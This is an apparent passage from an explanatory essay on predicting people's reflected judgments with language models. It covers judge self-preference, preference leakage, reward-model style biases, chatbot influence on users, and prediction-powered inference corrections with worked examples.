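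Judges may also pick their own bad answers because the question is too hard for them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) checked this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of being the better one and other models' wrong answers a chance 7.6 points higher, so this was confusion, not favouritism. On a set of open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points. When the researchers repeated four earlier experiments, only 51% of the findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

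The distinction matters for a developer choosing who should label her data. If a model favours its own answers, she can use a different model. If the question is too hard, another model of similar ability will probably get it wrong too. Both kinds of mistake do the same damage once they are in the training data.

Using a different model doesn't always make a test independent, either. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students. The score compares two judges' win rates for the same student, and measures how far the rate from the student's own teacher exceeds the average of the two, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average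 is 50% and the excess is 10/50 = 20%.

The average excess was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini with one of the student models, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the problem doesn't affect every pair. It got worse as the share of AI-written training data rose, with no clear safe level, and was stronger on subjective questions than on mathematics. When the judges only chose between answers and the students learned from those choices, the excess fell to 5.2%. The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' writing, so asking a judge whether its student wrote an answer won't reveal the problem.

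The equivalent mistake with predicted reflected labels would be to train a predictor on one model's guesses and report its accuracy against a related model's guesses. The accuracy would be high even if no human had reached those conclusions. This study found the most leakage on subjective questions, and most questions that call for deliberation are subjective.

### How far models' preferences are from people's

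How much harm a loop does depends on how much the model's preferences differ from people's at the start. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three people per pair. Reward models and other AI judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a strong reward model's (+0.36).

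Part of the cause seems to be that reward models exaggerate small patterns in their training data. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models trained on such data disagreed with people on over half of the jargon pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. This cut disagreement to 32.5%, but disagreement rose slightly for flattery and list formatting.

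*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, flattery, overconfidence and the styles of particular models. A reward model that favours one model's style could strengthen that style with every round of training.

All the human choices in these comparisons were immediate judgments. People who spent twenty minutes on the same pairs might be less impressed by jargon, and so disagree even more with the reward models. They might also find that some of the plain answers were wrong. Until someone collects those judgments, 39.4% is only a rough guide to how far a reward model's preferences are from reflected ones.

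### When people reflect with an AI

Developers can avoid all of this by collecting labels from people, but many people now think things through with a chatbot. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. Each of 1,173 American participants read about one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, and rated their support on a seven-point scale. They then spent seven minutes either chatting with an AI that asked neutral questions, writing down their thoughts alone, or watching an unrelated video. Afterwards, they discussed the policy in groups of three.

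| | AI-guided reflection | Writing alone | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average size of change before the discussion | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average size of change by the end | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

After watching an irrelevant video, 17.4% of people changed their rating, which shows how much of this change is noise. The share was about 13 points higher with the AI than with the video, and about 7 points higher than with writing alone. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount, and the average direction of change was also similar. The similar direction is the better evidence that the AI didn't steer anyone. The researchers cite the similar amount, but people can move equally far in different directions. Neither result rules out steering in the ratings people gave straight after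 the chat, when a developer who wants individual reflected labels would probably collect them.

The same study's main finding is that groups had better discussions after AI-guided reflection, by about 0.3 standard deviations. But the same model guided the reflection and scored the discussions. If participants picked up its phrasing, it may have scored them higher for that. The researchers checked the scores against a second Google model and against human ratings of 108 messages, and found good agreement. A more direct check would test whether the model overrated the AI-guided groups in particular.

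A chatbot instructed to be neutral may still influence the people who use it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before writing their advice, participants either discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or read a fixed AI-written summary of it. The researchers had told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not recommend anything.

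Compared with the people who read the summary, those who chatted then gave more weight to personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones, such as tradition and caring for others. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a measure built from six-point ratings, and it had mostly faded by the next task. All three chatbots moved people in the same direction, so collecting more labels or switching between these chatbots wouldn't cancel the effect. Rahman and colleagues found that people's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict who shifted, so discarding labels from the people who liked it most wouldn't reliably remove the effect either.

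The shift doesn't by itself show that people moved towards the chatbots' own priorities. But suppose tenants in the toy loop who use the model during the weekend do move towards its answer, and end up halfway between H and M. With s = 0.1 and k = 0.8, the loop then settles at 0.522 instead of 0.536, because the real labels contain less independent information.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when a loop between people and a model leads everyone to a false belief. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people each make their own observations and tell an AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result, and people treat it as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said. If λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI, the group locks in a false belief when

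(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, trust values slightly above 0.1 are enough. The left side plays much the same role as k in a loop without real labels, since beliefs fed back through the loop fade if it is below 1 and grow if it is above. Unlike in that loop, people in this model keep making new observations, and below the threshold those observations lead them to the truth.

The evidence that this happens outside the mathematics is weaker. Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation in which 100 agents consulted an "authority" that summarised their opinions, and on all four topics the agents converged on an extreme view. But the agents and the authority were all the same model, GPT-4.1-Nano, so the result is weak evidence about people. They also analysed chats from 167,062 real users and found, as they had predicted, that the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned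 downwards when a new version of the chatbot arrived. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six of their measures pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant. Among users of the cheaper chatbot, the variety rose over the year as a whole.

### When circularity is acceptable

Human reflection is circular too. People approach reflective equilibrium by adjusting their principles and their judgments about particular cases to fit each other, without checking the result against an independent set of correct answers. If that is acceptable for people, it may seem unfair to object when a model revises its own conclusions until they are consistent.

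This is a reasonable defence of a model's conclusions as its own, but it doesn't make them predictions of anyone else's, because the model's equilibrium starts from the model's judgments. A tenant's equilibrium starts from her judgments, so if she ends up supporting the rent law, that is what she thinks after reflection. With k = 1 and no real labels, every value of M from 0 to 1 is stable, so stability isn't evidence that M matches the tenants.

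The defence is stronger if the person stays involved. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) argues for personalised AI advisers that reason with the user and confront her with mismatches between the values she states, the values she aspires to and her behaviour. She still makes the decision, which the paper argues should protect her values from being hijacked. Her final answer would be a real reflected label, as long as it's recorded as the result of reflecting with an AI. Reflecting with an AI is legitimate, and thinking alone isn't a neutral standard either. In the study of AI-guided reflection, people who wrote alone ended up with more extreme positions than those who watched the video. But the experiment with thinking partners shows that an adviser can change someone's priorities without recommending anything, so staying involved protects her only partly.

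Another defence is that the model's view may be closer to H than the immediate judgment is. If a model knows the statute, its prediction of what a rater will conclude after twenty minutes of checking can be more accurate than her first score. In the toy example, M is closer to H whenever it is between 0.5 and 0.7. With k = 1 and no real labels, a model that starts at 0.58 stays there. The training is entirely circular, but the model's error is 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the no-change baseline.

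A developer can't assume she is in this position, though. In the Shin-Kori poll, a prediction had to fall between 57.0% and 61.4% to beat the baseline, and none of the six simulated panels finished in that range. The *DeliberationBench* results are more encouraging, but they concern shifts in people's ratings, not the models' own views.

Repeated training on its own predictions can also move a model away from a good starting view. If k is 1.1, the model that started at 0.58 reaches 0.71 after ten rounds with no real labels, which is further from H than the immediate judgment is. So this defence works best for using a model's predictions once, on questions where someone has compared them with people's reflected judgments.

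Fresh human data are the most dependable protection, but the kind of data matters. Adding more immediate judgments pulls M towards I, however many people give them. Reflected labels from people who consulted the same model give less protection than they seem to, for the reason above. The amount of data needed depends on k. If k is 1, even a few real labels are eventually enough. If k is below 1, the loop settles at an average of H and I with weights s and (1 − s)(1 − k). For example, if k is 0.8, about 44% of the labels have to be real for M to settle within 0.02 of H.

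A developer can estimate k without any reflected labels. She asks the model for its own view on a few hundred questions, gives it people's immediate answers, has it predict their reflected ones, and calculates how much of the distance from I to M the predictions cover. If they cover nearly all of it regardless of the question, the model is probably reporting its own opinion as a forecast. Checking whether people really move that far requires their reflected answers.

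## Correcting predictions with a small sample of real reflection

A developer who has only a few hundred labels that people gave after reflection can use them to correct the average of thousands of predicted labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this with any model and how to calculate the remaining uncertainty.

The developer needs predictions for a large number of items, N, and both a prediction and a real label for a small number of other items, n. Call the prediction f and the real label Y. She averages the predictions on the large set, then adds the average error from the small one:

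corrected average = (average of f over the N items) + (average of Y − f over the n items).

If the model predicts yes too often, Y − f is negative on average, and adding it brings the estimate down. The two averages come from separate items, so their variances add:

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

Averaging the real labels alone would give a variance of Var(Y)/n. When N is very large, the first term nearly disappears, so the predictions help if the model's errors vary less than the labels do. The errors themselves can be large. If a model scored every answer exactly 3 points too high, for example, the correction would remove the whole error.

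### Ten thousand predictions and 200 labels

Suppose a model predicts whether raters would approve of each of 10,000 chatbot answers after checking it for twenty minutes, and it predicts yes for 70% of them. The developer then picks another 200 answers at random, and raters spend twenty minutes checking each one. The model wrongly predicts yes for 28 of these answers and wrongly predicts no for 4.

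The average error is (4 − 28)/200 = −0.12, so the corrected share is 0.70 − 0.12 = 58%.

The model is wrong on 32 of the 200 answers, so the average squared error is 0.16, and the variance of the errors is 0.16 − 0.12² = 0.1456. The variance of the estimate is 0.21/10,000 + 0.1456/200 ≈ 0.00075, which gives a standard error of about 0.027.

The 200 real labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42/200) ≈ 0.035. Reducing it to 0.027 without the model would take about 325 labels, so the predictions save about 125 labels, or 42 hours of checking. Without correction, the usual formula would give the model's estimate of 70% a standard error of only 0.005, even though that estimate is probably about 12 points too high.

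### When the predictor is poor

Now suppose the predictions are unrelated to what raters conclude. The model still predicts yes 70% of the time, but on the 200 answers it wrongly predicts yes 59 times and wrongly predicts no 35 times. The average error is again −0.12, and the corrected share is again 58%. But the errors now vary more than the labels do, so the standard error rises to 0.048. The developer could get the same precision from about 106 labels without the model, so using the 200 labels alone would have given a better estimate.

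Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

corrected average = (average of Y over the n items) + λ × (average of f over the N items − average of f over the n items).

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the model. The best weight is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(f)],

which the developer can estimate from her own data. For the useless model, λ is almost exactly 0, and she is back to the precision of her 200 labels. For the better model it is 0.72, and the 200 labels do the work of about 367, which is more than at full weight. The guarantee that weighting does no harm is for large samples, since with few labels the estimate of λ is itself noisy.

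The weight makes a big difference. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) had language models simulate answers to a dietary survey and two Pew opinion questions, using four methods and 100 real answers to each question. At full weight, the correction made the 100 answers worth 14% to 73% less than they were alone. The best weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3 and made the answers worth 1% to 14% more.

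Krsteski and colleagues also report that the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86% before correction, depending on the method, and by 3% to 5% after the weighted correction. Most of this improvement comes from the 100 people's answers. If adding the model increases the value of those answers by at most 14%, they would have given nearly as good an estimate without it.

### Immediate answers as the predictor

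The f in the formula does not have to come from a model. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that for averages, the original method is the same as one that survey researchers have used since the 1970s, and that the weighted version matches their regression estimator. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) connects the method to double sampling, in which researchers take a cheap measurement from many people and an expensive one from a few.

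A rater's immediate judgment is a cheap measurement of her reflected one. If f is the immediate judgment, Y − f is her shift, and the formula becomes

average after reflection = (average immediate judgment in the large group) + (average shift in the small sample).

Suppose 66% of the 10,000 immediate labels are yes. Raters check the 200 answers and change 20 labels from yes to no and 4 from no to yes. The estimate is again 58%, but the immediate labels differ from the reflected ones only 24 times, while the model's predictions differ 32 times. When the immediate labels are given full weight, the estimate is as precise as one from about 413 reflected labels alone.

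Immediate labels also take time to collect. At half a minute each, 10,000 take as long as 250 reflected labels, but here they add the equivalent of only 213. Collecting 2,000 would be a better use of time, since they take as long as 50 reflected labels and add the equivalent of about 158. A developer who already has the immediate labels spends no extra time collecting them.

Immediate answers predict reflected ones poorly when people haven't settled on a view. In the 2022 metaverse poll, Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly extreme answers moved towards the middle. Their figure implies a correlation of only about 0.3 between a person's immediate and reflected answers, if both sets of answers were about equally spread out. With a correlation that low, using immediate answers at full weight would make an estimate from 200 reflected answers only as precise as one from about 143 reflected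 answers alone. At the best weight, it would be as precise as one from about 220. A language model's predictions might well improve precision more.

The developer should therefore try both predictors on the same labelled items and compare the standard errors. She can also combine them in a regression. Krsteski and colleagues made part of this comparison in the dietary survey, using people's answers from a previous day as a baseline. Those answers missed average calorie intake by 7.6%, about the same as a fine-tuned model (7.0%) and far less than the other three methods (82% to 181%). But they don't report how many labels the previous day's answers would save after correction. That depends on how well the answers predict differences between people, which a predictor can do well even if its average is wrong.

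### How much surveys have saved

The method saves the most where models predict well. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labelled images with a model's help and 449 without it. People's opinions are harder to predict. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give a rule of thumb:

effective sample size ≈ n/(1 − R²),

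where R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions account for. An R² of 0.10 makes a sample worth 11% more, and an R² of 0.40 makes it worth 67% more.

Wei and Zhu tested 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, using census data on more than three million people as the large group. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier years of the same surveys made the samples worth 12.2% more on average for health questions and 7.5% more for opinion questions. With the best language models, the gains were 2.6% for health and 2.8% for opinions.

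Language models might compare better with statistical models on reflected judgments, because there are rarely earlier years of data to train those on. When Wei and Zhu predicted how people rated their own health, GPT-5-mini did about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers, and much better than one trained on 100. A developer with 200 reflected labels is closer to the second case. All the predictors in this study used only background traits such as age, education and occupation. Wei and Zhu think adding people's earlier answers could further reduce the number of real answers needed.

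*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from 2025. Researchers combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which was at most as precise as using 11,275 human decisions. Hullman and colleagues ask whether someone with enough real answers to measure a model's bias would be just as happy using those answers alone. She probably would be if adding predictions gained her only 3%, but the 63% gain in the worked example would be worth the trouble.

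*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a related score for a model, based on how many simulated answers a researcher can use while keeping the error bars reliable. No fixed number of real answers is always enough. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) lists several things that affect how many are needed, including the response rate, how much answers vary and which subgroup the researcher cares about.

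If a survey has several questions, it should collect real answers mainly for the questions where the model helps least. Under the rule in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), if two questions are equally important and cost the same per response, one with four times as much variance left after using the model's predictions gets twice as many respondents. The method predicts this variance from past surveys, and it achieved 61% to 79% of the gain possible if the variance were known exactly.

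None of these studies measured the savings for judgments after reflection. The 2018 slow-judgment data could provide a first estimate.

### Checks before paying for labels

A developer can rule out some models before anyone spends twenty minutes on an answer. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks that need little or no human data. In the study, models played a man, a woman or an average person and rated, on a six-point scale, how harmful various claims could be to particular groups.

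One check is for logical consistency. If simulated men give a claim an average rating of 2 and simulated women give it 4, the average person's rating can't be 5. The researchers tested this on four divisive topics with several models and prompts. Only 12 of 96 combinations put the average between the men's and women's ratings on at least 80% of claims.

The other check compares the model's ratings with what people who know the subject expect. Men and women should agree that "A circle is round" is harmless, but they should rate claims about abortion differently. None of the nine models met both expectations. Compared with a small survey, versions of GPT-3.5 tended to exaggerate gender differences on less divisive topics, while newer models, including GPT-5-mini, understated them on divisive ones. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on people's ratings of 40 claims corrected its exaggeration, but the model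 still failed most consistency tests.

In an earlier version of the paper, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) also checked whether answers stayed the same after a model update. Between two versions of GPT-3.5, simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans changed by about 2 points. A change like that would ruin a correction if the 10,000 predictions came from one version and the measured errors from the other.

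Similar checks would work for predicted shifts. A model should predict almost no average shift after people watch an unrelated video, and its predicted shift for all tenants should lie between its predictions for tenants with and without a repair dispute. But a model that always predicts no change would pass both, so the checks can only rule models out.

### What the correction leaves uncorrected

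The small sample has to resemble the rest. Suppose half of the 10,000 answers are about law and half about cooking, and the model overstates approval by 24 points on law but is right on average about cooking. A random sample will find an average error of about 12 points. If raters choose only cooking answers because those are quicker to check, they will find no average error, and the "corrected" share will stay at 70%. The standard error won't show the mistake. The same problem arises if only unusually careful people agree to spend twenty minutes reflecting, or if the raters reflect with help from the model whose predictions they are supposed to correct.

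The developer also can't use the same labels to train the predictor and to measure its errors, because the predictor will look more accurate on labels it was trained on. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 real answers between the two purposes, the error was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to use every label for both purposes. The developer divides the labels into several parts, trains a model on all but one, measures its errors on the remaining part, and repeats this for each part.

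A correction for the whole population can be wrong for a group within it. In the dietary survey, the correction reduced a fine-tuned model's error for six of the seven groups that Krsteski and colleagues examined, but raised the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

A corrected average doesn't show which labels are wrong, and this is the bigger problem for a developer who wants training data. In the worked example, about 1,400 of the 10,000 predicted labels are probably wrong yeses and about 200 are wrong noes. If she changed 1,200 yeses to noes at random to bring the share of yeses down to 58%, about 240 of the changes would fix a mistake and 960 would make a correct label wrong. The number of wrong labels would rise from about 1,600 to 2,320.

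A reward model trained on the original labels would learn whatever the wrong labels have in common, such as a preference for answers that cite a statute confidently. If the 200 real labels were added to the training data, they would make up only about 2% of it.

She could instead try using the formula to correct the average error on the labels, which training minimises. *PPI++* does this for regressions, where a few hundred labels may be enough to estimate a handful of coefficients. But a reward model can have billions of parameters, so it could probably fit the 200 real labels without learning anything that applies to other answers.

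The correction is more useful for testing a chatbot after training. To compare two chatbots, the developer needs only the share of each one's answers that raters would approve of after checking, so she doesn't have to know which individual predictions are wrong.
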